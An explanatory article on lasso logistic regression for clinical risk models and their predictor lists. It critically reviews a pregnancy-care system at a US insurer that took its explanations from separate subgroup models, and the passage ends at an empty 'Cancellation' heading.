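# Explaining risk predictions with separate sparse models for patient subgroups

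## Sparse risk models and the predictor lists read from them

A clinical risk model uses the diagnoses, prescriptions and tests in a patient's record up to some date to estimate the probability of a later event, such as a hospital admission or a complication of pregnancy. Hospitals and health insurers use these probabilities to decide whom to contact first. The nurse who makes the call usually also wants a reason, and if the model is simple enough, the reason can be a short list of the entries that carry the most weight. But a single model for all patients gives only one such list, and codes for past disease can fill the top of it, which is little help with a patient who never had the disease.

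One remedy is to split patients by clinical history, for example into those with and without earlier diabetes, and fit a separate sparse model (one that uses only a small share of the available features) to each subgroup. The model for a patient's subgroup then supplies the reasons for that patient's risk. *Closing the Gap in High-Risk Pregnancy Care Using Machine Learning* (Mozannar, Utsumi and colleagues, 2023) describes a pregnancy-care system that works this way but still takes the risk itself from a global model, fitted to all patients together.

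### Turning a record into yes/no features

An insurance claims history is a dated list of codes. Every visit adds codes for the diagnoses, procedures, drugs and doctor's specialty. The dataset in *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation* (Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues, 2020) has 37,004 distinct codes for 121,593 patients of a US insurer. Regression requires a fixed-length row of numbers for each patient, so the analyst picks a prediction date and a time window that ends on it. Each code becomes a feature that is 1 if the code occurs in the window and 0 otherwise.

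Models usually use several windows at once. The default ones in OHDSI's *Using FeatureExtraction*, the guide to a software package that builds such features, reach back 30, 180 and 365 days. If a patient's only diabetes code dates from 100 days before the prediction date, the three diabetes features are 0, 1 and 1. If the code were from the week before the prediction date, all three would be 1. Ten codes from that week would give the same values, because the features don't record counts.

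Each patient's row is long and nearly all zeros. Fridgeirsson, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data*, had between 29,548 and 72,254 candidate features in each of five US databases, even with a single one-year window. After they dropped every feature present in fewer than 0.1% of patients, the models that kept all the remaining features still had 4,013 coefficients on average. A zero means only that nobody entered the code, and as Fridgeirsson and colleagues point out, a patient can have diabetes without a diabetes record.

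### Logistic regression with a lasso penalty

Logistic regression gives each feature $x_j$ a coefficient $\beta_j$, adds up a score $s$ and squeezes the score into a probability $p$:

$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The product $\beta_j x_j$ is the feature's contribution to the patient's score. A yes/no feature contributes either its whole coefficient or zero. With an intercept $\beta_0$ of −3, a patient with no codes has a risk of 4.7%. A diabetes code with a coefficient of 1.2 raises the score to −1.8 and the risk to 14%.

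Ordinary logistic regression picks the coefficients that fit the data best, and with thousands of features some of what it fits is chance. The lasso puts a price on large coefficients. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced it for linear regression as a cap on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the measure of misfit. For logistic regression the objective is

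$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had the outcome and 0 otherwise. The first part is small when the model gave high probability to what actually happened. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between fit and coefficient size. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary logistic regression, and at a large enough $\lambda$ every coefficient is zero except the intercept, which carries no penalty. Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation: they fit on part of the data, check the predictions on the rest, and keep the value that predicts best. (Some software asks for the inverse, $C$, so a smaller $C$ means fewer features.)

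Why does this give exact zeros, when it could just give small numbers? The easiest place to see it is linear regression with uncorrelated features, each scaled so that its squared values sum to 1. With half the squared error as the measure of misfit, the problem falls apart into one small problem per coefficient. Write $b_j$ for the least-squares coefficient, the one with no penalty. The lasso coefficient is the value of $\beta_j$ that minimises

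$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_j - b_j)^2 + \lambda|\beta_j|$$

Take $b_j$ positive. Above zero the slope of this expression is $\beta_j - b_j + \lambda$, which vanishes at $\beta_j = b_j - \lambda$. If $b_j$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the slope is positive all the way up from zero, and the minimum is at zero itself. The negative case is the mirror image, so

$$\hat\beta_j = \operatorname{sign}(b_j)\,\max(|b_j| - \lambda,\; 0)$$

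Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Each coefficient moves towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping if it reaches zero. Here is the effect on three made-up coefficients, compared with that of ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients instead.

| Least squares | Lasso, λ = 0.3 | Lasso, λ = 0.6 | Ridge, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| −0.50 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.38 |
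| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Ridge divides every coefficient by the same 1.3, so none reaches zero. The lasso subtracts a fixed amount from each coefficient's magnitude, which can set coefficients to zero and also distorts their proportions. The first coefficient was 1.8 times the size of the second before shrinkage and is three times its size at $\lambda = 0.3$, so the gaps in a lasso ranking can look larger than the data warrant.

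Real codes are correlated, and logistic regression has no formula this simple, but the kink in $|\beta_j|$ at zero still produces exact zeros. Sparse models can still be large. Across the 21 outcomes and five databases studied by Fridgeirsson and colleagues, the lasso kept a median of 189 features. Many of those probably matter very little. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) warns that the lasso often includes variables with very weak effects, so a nonzero coefficient on its own is weak evidence that a code is important.

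### Reading the predictor list

A list of 189 coefficients is too long to read during a phone call, so the usual shortcut is to sort them by absolute size and show the top few, with the sign giving the direction of the effect. This predictor list only makes sense if the coefficients are comparable.

For example, a coefficient of 0.04 per year of age looks tiny beside 0.5 for an asthma code, but a twenty-year age difference adds 0.8 to the score. If age is measured in decades, the coefficient becomes 0.4. This change of units doesn't affect the predictions of an ordinary regression, but it changes the fitted model in the lasso, which penalises a coefficient of 0.4 ten times as much as one of 0.04. Features therefore need a common scale before fitting as well as before ranking. The usual method is standardisation, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

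*The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows that no choice of scaling is neutral for yes/no codes. If a share $q$ of patients have a code, its variance is $q(1-q)$ and its standard deviation is the square root of that, which is 0.5 when half the patients have the code and about 0.1 when one in a hundred does. In linear regression with uncorrelated features, ignoring noise, the number that goes into the soft-thresholding formula is proportional to the true effect times the standard deviation if the analyst standardises the code, and to the true effect times the variance if the code stays as 0 and 1. To survive the same penalty, a code that one in a hundred patients have therefore needs an effect five times as strong as a code that half have after standardisation, and about 25 times as strong without it.

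In practice, yes/no features are often left unscaled. The clean-up step in OHDSI's package divides each feature by its largest value, which leaves a yes/no code unchanged. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 yes/no features, Larsson and Wallin gave 20 features the same true effect but varied their balance of yes and no values. With no scaling, the estimate for the least balanced feature, where 99% of observations had the same value, was consistently zero. Dividing by the variance removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier. In one of their real datasets, the features with the five largest coefficients under standardisation all had coefficients of zero when they divided by the maximum instead.

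The order of a predictor list depends on the scale of its coefficients, so a reviewer should also ask which scale was used. After fitting on standardised features, an analyst can convert each coefficient back to the original 0/1 scale by dividing it by the feature's standard deviation. Suppose a code found in 1% of patients has a converted coefficient of 1.0, and a code found in half of them has 0.3. On the standardised scale the coefficients are roughly 0.10 and 0.15, which reverses their order. Codes that split patients more evenly rank higher on the standardised scale. The converted scale is the right one for explaining a single patient's prediction, because it gives the amount that having the code adds to that patient's score.

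Coded data also contain many near-duplicate features. A diagnosis, the drug for it and the lab test that monitors it tend to appear together. The time windows add more overlap, because any code from the last 30 days also switches on the 180-day and 365-day features. If two features are identical, only the sum of their coefficients affects the fit. The lasso penalty is the same for coefficients of 0.6 and 0 as for 0.3 and 0.3, so both solutions have the same objective value. When features are nearly identical, small chance variations in the sample determine how the weight is divided between them. Fridgeirsson and colleagues describe the lasso as tending to pick one feature from a correlated group more or less at random and set the other coefficients to zero.

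A code on the list therefore often stands in for a whole cluster of correlated codes, and a code missing from the list may be just as predictive as one that is on it. How much the lists change when the data change slightly is a serious concern for small subgroups. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed mixing the lasso and ridge penalties so that strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or leave together, which makes the list longer. In the comparison by Fridgeirsson and colleagues, the elastic net kept a median of 245 features and the lasso 189, with no significant difference in how well they ranked patients by risk.

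### Three ways to score a model

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that kind of ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy is the share of patients whom the model puts on the correct side of a cut-off, here a risk of 50%. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. Fridgeirsson and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions into ten equally wide bands of risk and averaging the gap between predicted and observed risk.

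These measures can disagree badly. Take five patients and two invented models.

| Patient | Had the outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | no | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 4 | no | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | no | 0.55 | 0.20 |

There are six ways to pair a patient who had the outcome with one who did not. Model A orders all six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1, but it predicts a risk above 50% for every patient and so classifies only two of the five correctly, an accuracy of 40%. Model B orders three of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, but its accuracy is 80%.

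Model A's errors come from poor calibration. It predicts an average risk of 71% when 40% of the patients had the outcome, while Model B's average of 32% is much closer. Subtracting 0.25 from each of Model A's predictions raises its accuracy to 100% and leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the predictions stay in the same order.

Accuracy is especially misleading for rare outcomes. In one of Kodialam and colleagues' tasks, predicting death within a six-month window, 1.8% of patients died. A model that gave everyone the same low risk would be 98.2% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. Their lasso model reached an AUROC of 0.834, ahead of two earlier neural networks at 0.822 and 0.831 and behind their own new one at 0.856. That is a respectable result for a model that can be written out as a sorted list. Researchers still use the lasso as a baseline. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative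 ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026), for example, includes a lasso logistic regression among the models it compares for predicting hospital admissions of elderly patients.

### A confusing name

Mozannar and colleagues call their subgroup models GROUP-Lasso. They divide patients into groups and fit an ordinary lasso, with the objective written out above, to each group separately. The name is easy to confuse with the group lasso, an older and different technique that divides features into blocks within a single model, which can cover all the patients. The group lasso penalises each block as a unit, so either all the coefficients in a block are zero or the whole block stays in the model.

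Stiglic, Povalej Brzan and colleagues (2015), in *Comprehensible Predictive Modeling Using Regularized Logistic Regression and Comorbidity Based Features*, used the real group lasso on 61,111 discharge records from children's hospitals in California to look for pairs of diagnoses whose combination helped predict readmission within 30 days. The block structure let a pair enter the model only along with its two individual diagnoses. They fitted each model to children with all kinds of medical histories together.

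## The pregnancy-care system that took its explanations from subgroup models

Nurses at Independence Blue Cross, a health insurer in Philadelphia, telephone pregnant members at high risk of complications to teach them about their conditions and medicines and help coordinate their care. Software searches insurance claims for candidates, and a nurse reviews each record to decide whether to call. In interviews with Mozannar and colleagues, the nurses said that many candidates were no longer pregnant or had a low risk, and that they couldn't see why the software had picked a particular woman.

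Some of this comes from how insurers pay. A provider often gets one bundled payment for the care around a birth, so it may not submit claims for a complication until the pregnancy is over. The researchers therefore built a first model to identify pregnancies sooner, which combines a list of codes that indicate pregnancy with a lasso fitted to everything else in the record. Across the whole test set, the median delay after the true start of pregnancy was 57 days, both with this model and with the code list alone. The results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the model finds pregnancies 57 days earlier than code-based methods. The model identified pregnancies earlier for only about 4% of members. Among the members of this group who had complications, the median delay fell from 78 days to 53.

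The second model, which estimates the risk of complications, led to the subgroup models. The nurses chose its two outcomes, gestational diabetes and gestational hypertension (diabetes and high blood pressure that begin during pregnancy), because they thought telephone advice could help with both.

### The global model

The data cover 12,243 women, of whom 16.9% had gestational hypertension and 9.4% gestational diabetes. For each woman, the researchers picked ten dates between three months before the pregnancy and its end, and computed her features at each date, which gave 122,430 rows. The time windows reach back 30, 180, 365, 730 and 10,000 days, the last of which covers the whole record. The paper's text lists 112,322 features for this model and a little over 60,000 for the pregnancy-detection model, but a table in the paper reverses the two counts.

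Only about a quarter of the women had a complication. To compensate for the imbalance, Mozannar and colleagues weighted each row by the inverse of its outcome's share of the training data. Suppose for simplicity that there are two classes, with 26% of rows having a complication and 74% having none. Each row with a complication then counts 1/0.26 ≈ 3.8 times and each row without one counts 1/0.74 ≈ 1.4 times, which gives the two classes the same total weight. The weights also multiply the predicted odds of a complication by about 2.8, so a woman whose true risk is 26% gets a prediction of around 50%.

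The researchers compared the lasso with the elastic net and with XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up many small decision trees.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.761 | 76.8% |
| Elastic net | 0.736 | 71.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.770 | 68.7% |

They chose the lasso, which had the best accuracy and nearly the best AUROC. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because about 74% of the test rows belong to women who had neither complication. Always predicting "no complication" would be more accurate than two of the three models and come within three percentage points of the lasso. XGBoost ranks patients slightly better than the lasso, and its low accuracy may only mean that its scores fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

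The confidence intervals are also too narrow. The paper gives a 95% interval of 76.2% to 77.3% for the lasso's accuracy, which is what the formula gives for 24,490 independent predictions. But the 24,490 rows in the test set come from 2,449 women, and ten snapshots of one pregnancy are far from independent. In the worst case, where each woman's ten predictions are either all right or all wrong, the interval should be about three times as wide.

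At its usual cut-off, the lasso missed 57.4% of the women who went on to have a complication. Of those it caught, it flagged about 60% before the pregnancy began, so those predictions must have been based on earlier records.

### Splitting the women by history

Many variants of diabetes and hypertension codes had the largest coefficients in the global lasso. Earlier disease does predict both outcomes, but the researchers' outcome definitions may have made these coefficients larger. They began with pregnancies that had ICD-10 diagnosis codes in the ranges O24.11–O24.93 and O10.011–O16.9, which both include codes for disease that began before pregnancy. They collected the most frequent diagnosis codes from these pregnancies, and nurses checked the list against the records of 20 members. The check added methyldopa, a blood-pressure drug, to the codes for gestational hypertension. A woman with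 long-standing high blood pressure who took methyldopa while pregnant could therefore count as a new case, which her earlier hypertension codes would predict almost by definition.

To get past these old codes, Mozannar and colleagues fitted the GROUP-Lasso models to four subgroups of women: those with a history of diabetes only, hypertension only, both, or neither. The 2024 revision of the paper doesn't give the subgroup sizes, but an appendix to the earlier version lists them as row counts, which can be divided by ten to get the number of women.

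| History | Women | In training set | In test set | Had a complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10,563 | 6,344 | 2,140 | 20% |
| Hypertension | 1,210 | 727 | 210 | 68% |
| Diabetes | 307 | 185 | 62 | 64% |
| Both | 163 | 89 | 37 | 88% |

These numbers are a stronger argument for splitting than anything the paper says about it. Women with no history are 86% of the total and, because there are so many of them, 64% of the women who had a complication. A predictor list of old diabetes and hypertension codes is no use for nearly two thirds of the women the nurses should be calling.

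Every woman in a subgroup has the same answer to the question that defined it, so that answer can't distinguish between them, which leaves room on the list for other factors. Utsumi (2022) generalizes this idea in *Explaining Machine Learning Models for Early Detection of Pregnancy Risk*, a master's thesis from the same project. An explanation should account for what the clinician probably already understands about the patient, and it has to handle data with very many features, many of them redundant. A nurse with the record open can see that a woman has diabetes, but she might miss the fifth or tenth most important factor in a long history of claims.

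How well the split does this depends on what counts as history, which the paper defines inconsistently. The main text refers to a prior history of diabetes and hypertension, but the caption of the results table refers to a prior history of *gestational* diabetes or *gestational* hypertension. Under the second definition, a woman who has had diabetes for ten years and is pregnant for the first time belongs to the no-history subgroup, since she can't have had a complication in an earlier pregnancy. That subgroup would include enough women like her to push diabetes codes back up the list that was supposed to be free of them.

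We could settle this by looking at the four predictor lists, but the paper doesn't print them. It also doesn't report whether the lists stay the same when the data change a little, for example after refitting on random subsets of the women. That is a serious omission when the smallest subgroup has 89 women to train on and there are more than 100,000 features to choose from.

The penalty strength in the subgroup models is also unknown. The researchers tried five values of $C$, the inverse penalty strength, kept the one with the highest product of AUROC and accuracy on validation data, and report a single winner, $C = 0.001$. The same value can't have worked in all four subgroups, assuming that $C$ multiplies the summed misfit of all the rows, as it does in scikit-learn, a standard Python library. Take the simplified version with two equally weighted classes, and start from a model with no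 features in it, which predicts 50% for everyone. Let $d$ be the difference between the share of rows with a complication that have a certain code and the share of rows without one that have it. With $n$ training rows, the code can get a nonzero coefficient in the empty model only if

$$\frac{C\,n\,|d|}{2} > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad |d| > \frac{2}{C\,n}$$

For the global model, with 73,450 training rows, this means that some code must be at least 2.7 percentage points more common in one class than in the other. For the women with both histories, with only 890 rows, the difference would have to exceed 225 percentage points. The largest possible difference is 100 points, so at $C = 0.001$ this subgroup's list would contain no codes. The researchers presumably tuned each subgroup model separately, but a reader who wanted to reproduce the lists would have to guess the settings.

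### Worse ranking, higher accuracy

Mozannar and colleagues then compared the two approaches on the women in the test set, by subgroup. In the table below, the global model is the same in every row, and GROUP-Lasso is the one of the four subgroup models that matches the row.

| History | AUROC, global | AUROC, GROUP-Lasso | Accuracy, global | Accuracy, GROUP-Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.667 | 0.596 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
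| Hypertension | 0.708 | 0.657 | 0.647 | 0.708 |
| Diabetes | 0.706 | 0.675 | 0.570 | 0.622 |
| Both | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.568 | 0.624 |

The global model ranks women better than GROUP-Lasso in all four subgroups but is less accurate. The nurses need a ranking because they can't call everyone, so the researchers kept the global model for the predictions. They used GROUP-Lasso only to choose the features shown as reasons, reasoning that these went beyond the history the nurses already knew.

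The paper gives no confidence intervals for this table, and those for the smaller subgroups would be very wide. If the AUROC compares women who had a complication with women who had none, the figures for women with both histories are based on 34 test women with a complication and three without. A rough formula that counts each woman once puts the standard error of the 0.635 in that row at about 0.15, so the fall from 0.757 could easily be chance. The standard error is about 0.07 for the diabetes subgroup and 0.04 for the hypertension subgroup, and the differences there aren't clear either.

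In the no-history subgroup, however, the fall from 0.667 to 0.596 is very unlikely to be chance, because there are 2,140 test women and the standard error is about 0.016. This subgroup needs the list most, but its model is the weakest of the four. At 0.596, the model ranks these women only a little better than chance, so the features at the top of its list don't separate them well.

The size of the fall is also hard to explain. A shortage of data is probably not the cause, because this model was trained on 6,344 of the 7,345 women in the training set. Leaving out the other 14%, who had quite different histories, shouldn't much affect how well it ranks women without a history. The tuning may be responsible, since selecting for the product of AUROC and accuracy can sacrifice some ranking ability for accuracy, although on the test data the global model has the higher product in this subgroup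 as well (0.520 against 0.473). Alternatively, the global model may have learned something from the women with a history that also holds for the others, such as how much weight to give a raised glucose result. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Was it calibration?

Mozannar and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to better calibration when each subgroup has its own model. That could be true, since a global model's predictions can be too high on average for one subgroup and too low for another, and a separate model with its own intercept can correct this without ranking patients any better. But they report no measure of calibration for either approach, and accuracy is a poor substitute for one.

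The class weights are a reason to doubt the models' calibration. If the researchers computed the weights within each subgroup, complications carried half the total weight in the no-history model's training data, although a fifth of the women had one. That model's raw outputs would be far too high, and those of the model for women with both histories would be too low. Neither set of outputs would be calibrated until someone converted them back to undo the weighting.

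The gain in the no-history subgroup has an even simpler possible explanation, which is that GROUP-Lasso could have gained its 1.3 points over the global model just by predicting complications less often. In that subgroup, 80.6% of the test women had no complication, so a model that never predicted one would be more accurate than both the global model (78.0%) and GROUP-Lasso (79.3%).

The meaning of "accuracy" is less certain for the other subgroups, because the paper describes the task in two ways. In some places the model predicts whether a woman will have either complication, and in another it predicts whether she will have gestational diabetes, gestational hypertension or neither. If the prediction is yes/no, the results are very strange. About 92% of the test women with both histories had a complication, yet the global model would have been right for only 57% of them, even though its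 largest coefficients are for those two histories. If there are three possible outcomes, 57% is unremarkable, because 46% of these women had gestational diabetes, 46% had gestational hypertension and 8% had neither.

The three-way reading therefore seems more likely, and it suggests another source for the gains. In the diabetes subgroup, 55% of the test women had gestational diabetes and 13% had gestational hypertension. In the hypertension subgroup, 8% had gestational diabetes and 62% had gestational hypertension. A subgroup model can become more accurate by learning which complication is most common in its subgroup, but that doesn't help anyone decide whom to call.

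The paper's check for racial bias shows that accuracy is a poor way to compare groups when the outcome is more common in one than another. The global model was right for 77.4% of White women and 68.1% of Black women, but it was better at ranking Black women by risk (AUROC 0.787 against 0.740). Race was on record for only about 53% of the members. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that different base rates could account for the lower accuracy, as 44.0% of the Black women had a complication, compared with 24.6% of the White women. Predicting no complication for anyone would have been right for about 56% of the Black women and 75% of the White women. The model improved on that by about 12 points for Black women and 2 for White women. The four history subgroups have base rates from 20% to 88%, so comparing their accuracy calls for even more caution.

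A simple test of the calibration explanation, for a yes/no outcome, is to keep the global model and add one constant per subgroup to the women's scores, four constants in all. Each is chosen on validation data so that the subgroup's average prediction matches its observed rate. This can't change the order of the women within a subgroup, so the AUROCs would stay at 0.667, 0.708, 0.706 and 0.757. If the accuracies then rose to the level of GROUP-Lasso, the separate models would have improved prediction only by correcting the average. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

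### Two nurses, 18 patients at a time

Even if the model is weak, its lists could still help a nurse by drawing her attention to a code that she would otherwise have overlooked. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with two nurses from the programme, who looked at patient records in a mock-up of their dashboard and judged which patients would develop a complication. There were three conditions with 18 patients in each. The nurses saw only the record in the first, the record and the model's prediction in the second, and the evidence for the prediction as well in the third. To show the evidence, the mock-up coloured codes associated with complications red, with a stronger red for a stronger association, and codes associated with the absence of complications green.

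The nurses also wrote notes on each patient. The researchers counted the patients whose notes contained information beyond age, race and any history of diabetes or hypertension.

| | Record only | With prediction | With prediction and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1, accuracy | 56% | 72% | 67% |
| Nurse 2, accuracy | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Nurse 1, patients with fuller notes | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Nurse 2, patients with fuller notes | 10 | 5 | 11 |

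None of the improvements in accuracy is statistically significant, as the researchers acknowledge. Even the largest, nurse 2's increase from 6 patients judged correctly to 12, has a p-value of about 0.09 in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

Both nurses scored 67% when they had all the help available (last column), which is what they would have scored by copying the model every time. The researchers picked the 18 patients so that the model was right about 12 and wrong about six, because they wanted to see whether the nurses would catch its errors. Answering "yes" for every patient would also have scored 67%, since 12 of the 18 had a complication.

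According to the earlier version of the paper, the screen in the second and third conditions also showed whether the patient had a history of diabetes or hypertension, which the nurses had to find in the claims in the first condition. Nurse 1 told the researchers that such a history, or a complication in an earlier pregnancy, is usually enough to make the decision. So the jump from the first condition to the second might come from the model, or from displaying the patient's history, which a simple database query could supply.

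The comparison between the second and third conditions is cleaner, because the main difference is the evidence. From the second to the third, one nurse got one fewer patient right and the other got two more right. Their notes changed more. With the evidence, both nurses wrote fuller notes for about twice as many patients, mentioning details such as polycystic ovary syndrome, obesity, twins and a raised glucose result. This is the best sign in the study that the evidence directs nurses' attention to something new.

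The result looks weaker when compared with the first condition, in which the nurses had no model and wrote fuller notes for 10 patients each. Seeing only a prediction seems to have made them search the record less thoroughly, and adding the evidence brought them back to slightly above where they had started. Many of the extra items, such as cervical problems and previous premature births, are also more relevant to other pregnancy risks than to the two outcomes the model predicts. Recording them may be good nursing, but it makes the notes an imprecise measure of whether the explanation worked.

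For the 12 patients whom the model got right, an appendix to the earlier version reports how often each nurse's decision on whether to call agreed with the prediction. Nurse 1 agreed on three patients in the first condition and four in each of the others. Nurse 2 agreed on seven without seeing the prediction, and on only three after seeing it. These decisions can't be the judgements behind the accuracy figures, because nurse 2 was right about 12 patients in the third condition, and someone who rejects nine of the model's 12 correct answers can be right about nine at most. The nurses apparently treated the decision to call, which the programme depends on, as quite separate from the question of whether the patient would have a complication.

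The nurses' comments were more favourable. Both said the highlighted codes helped them find the relevant information faster, especially in a long history. Nurse 2 found that some of the evidence made no sense but was easy to ignore, and preferred getting the useful codes with some junk to getting a very short list. In an earlier test of the pregnancy-detection model, the explanations were in a separate tab and slowed the work. A nurse took 55 seconds per judgement with the model's output and 45 without it. The researchers then moved the evidence into the record itself, and they think how they presented it matters as much as how they computed it.

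However, no condition in the study showed the nurses evidence from the global model, so it is impossible to tell whether splitting patients into subgroups contributed to the fuller notes. Colouring codes by their global coefficients, and leaving out the diabetes and hypertension codes, might have worked just as well.

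## Why a global model ranks some risk factors low

Whether the nurses needed subgroup models depends on why the more useful codes ranked low in the global model. Many codes for one past disease can fill the top of the list. A global model also averages an effect that exists in only some patients over all of them, which makes it look weaker, and opposite effects in different patients can cancel out. Finally, a code for a past disease can account for the effect of whatever led to that disease, so the causes rank low. Subgroup models help when effects are averaged or cancel out. Repeated codes for one disease have simpler remedies, and splitting the patients doesn't separate the effect of a past disease from the effects of its causes.

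### Crowding

Many variants of the same few codes topped the global pregnancy model's list, even though the lasso tends to keep only one of several near-identical features. Codes that mean almost the same thing can appear in different women's records. For example, one woman's record may list type 2 diabetes without complications, another's may list diabetes with eye disease, and a third's may show only a prescription for metformin. If the lasso dropped any of these codes, the model would underestimate the risk of women whose records show no other sign of diabetes.

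Suppose past diabetes adds 1.5 to a woman's score, any of six codes can record it, and each woman with diabetes has just one of them. All six codes then get a coefficient of about 1.5. A raised glucose result with a coefficient of 0.9 ranks seventh, so a list of the top five omits it, even though it is the second most important fact in the model. The pregnancy model has five time windows, so six diabetes codes could take up to 30 places in its ranking.

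One fix is to merge the six codes into one feature that is 1 if the woman has any of them, which moves the glucose result up to second place. For two codes, this "or" feature is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, so a woman with both codes counts once. Deciding how far to merge is harder. Chen, Aseltine and colleagues (2022), in *Tree-Guided Rare Feature Selection and Logic Aggregation with Electronic Health Records Data*, point out that the common practice of keeping only the first few digits of every diagnosis code loses detail even where it matters. Their method uses the hierarchy of the codes, in which F43.2 covers adjustment disorders and F43.20 to F43.25 are specific kinds. A penalty favors merging codes that share a parent, and the data determine how far up each branch the merging goes. In their study of suicide risk, this improved predictions and made the model easier to read.

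An analyst can merge related codes in the display without refitting the model. Contributions add up, so three diabetes features that contribute 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to a woman's score can appear as one line, "history of diabetes, 1.8". If the nurse already knows about the diabetes, the software can leave that line out.

### Dilution

The effect of carrying more than one baby on the risk of cervical insufficiency, in which the cervix opens too early in pregnancy, depends on whether the woman has given birth before. In *Identification of risk factors for incident cervical insufficiency*, it multiplied the odds by 8.44 in women with no earlier birth (95% interval 5.20 to 13.68), but by only 1.19 in the others (0.73 to 1.95). The logarithms of these odds ratios are the logistic coefficients, 2.13 and 0.17. The two estimates are about equally precise, so a single coefficient for all the women would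 be near the midpoint, at an odds ratio of about 3.2, which is far too low for women with no earlier birth and far too high for the others.

This effect is strong enough to survive being averaged. Soft thresholding shows when a weaker one would disappear. Take a numerical outcome, $n$ patients, and $p$ uncorrelated predictors with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. A predictor's least-squares coefficient is then roughly the average of $x_i y_i$ over the patients. If the predictor has no effect, its coefficient varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the largest of $p$ such chance values is typically about

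$$c = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log p}{n}}$$

To keep chance findings off the list, the penalty has to remove every coefficient up to about $c$.

Suppose a predictor has an effect $b$ in a fraction $q$ of the patients and none in the rest. The global model averages the effect over all patients, so its coefficient is about $qb$ before shrinkage. The coefficient remains nonzero after shrinkage if $qb > c$, or $b > c/q$. A model fitted to the subgroup alone estimates the full $b$, but it has only $qn$ patients, which raises the noise threshold from $c$ to $c/\sqrt{q}$.

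If the predictor instead has the same effect in everyone, the global model keeps it whenever $b$ exceeds $c$. The subgroup model still needs $c/\sqrt{q}$. With 10,000 patients, 1,000 predictors, $\sigma = 1$ and a subgroup of one patient in ten, the smallest effects that survive are:

| | Global model | Subgroup model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect only in the subgroup | $c/q$ = 0.37 | $c/\sqrt{q}$ = 0.12 |
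| Same effect in everyone | $c$ = 0.04 | $c/\sqrt{q}$ = 0.12 |

Splitting therefore reveals effects between 0.12 and 0.37 that exist only in the subgroup, but misses shared effects between 0.04 and 0.12. Both thresholds change by a factor of $1/\sqrt{q}$, about 3.2 here.

Dilution affects how the global model ranks risk factors, as well as which ones survive shrinkage. For example, the global model shrinks an effect of 0.5 that exists only in the subgroup to a coefficient of 0.013, and an effect of 0.1 that all patients share to 0.063. It therefore ranks the subgroup effect lower, even though that effect is five times as strong for these patients. The subgroup model gives the two effects coefficients of 0.38 and zero, so it ranks the stronger one first but omits the shared one, which is also a real risk factor.

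*Pretraining and the Lasso* (Craig, Pilanci and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of this for groups of equal size. Under its assumptions, the pooled lasso approximates each predictor's average coefficient across the groups, minus some shrinkage. It recovers the true predictors if the average for each one exceeds a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log(p-s)/n}$, where $s$ is the number of true predictors. With $K$ groups, separate models need $K$ times as much total data as the pooled model to recover predictors that all the groups share.

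They also ran simulations with five groups of 100 observations and scored each approach on how well it picked out the real features, where 100 meant it selected all of them and nothing else. When every real feature mattered in only one group, the pooled lasso scored between 52 and 65, depending on the amount of noise, and the separate models scored 67 or 68. When all the real features had the same effect in every group, the pooled lasso scored about 50 and the separate models between 21 and 30. The effects were strong enough in the less noisy of these runs that the separate models can't have missed many real features, so their low scores must come mostly from selecting false ones. Cross-validation often gives a lighter penalty than the one that gives the threshold $c$, and fitting five models creates five chances to select noise. In practice, splitting can therefore add false risk factors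 to a list as well as remove real ones.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what splitting could do in the pregnancy data. Women with no history of diabetes or hypertension are 86% of the total. For an effect that exists only in them, the subgroup threshold is 7% below the global one, so there is very little dilution. The global coefficients for their other codes are already close to an average over women like them, so if their list was unhelpful, crowding is the more likely reason. For the 1.3% of women with both histories, the factor $1/\sqrt{q}$ is almost nine. A separate model could reveal a lot about them, but with so few women it would also miss most of the effects they share with everyone else.

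These figures assume that a predictor is equally common inside and outside the subgroup. For a rare yes/no code, $q$ should be the share of patients *with the code* who belong to the subgroup. Nearly all women with an insulin prescription have diabetes, so the global coefficient for insulin is effectively the coefficient for women with diabetes, even if few women have diabetes.

### Cancellation

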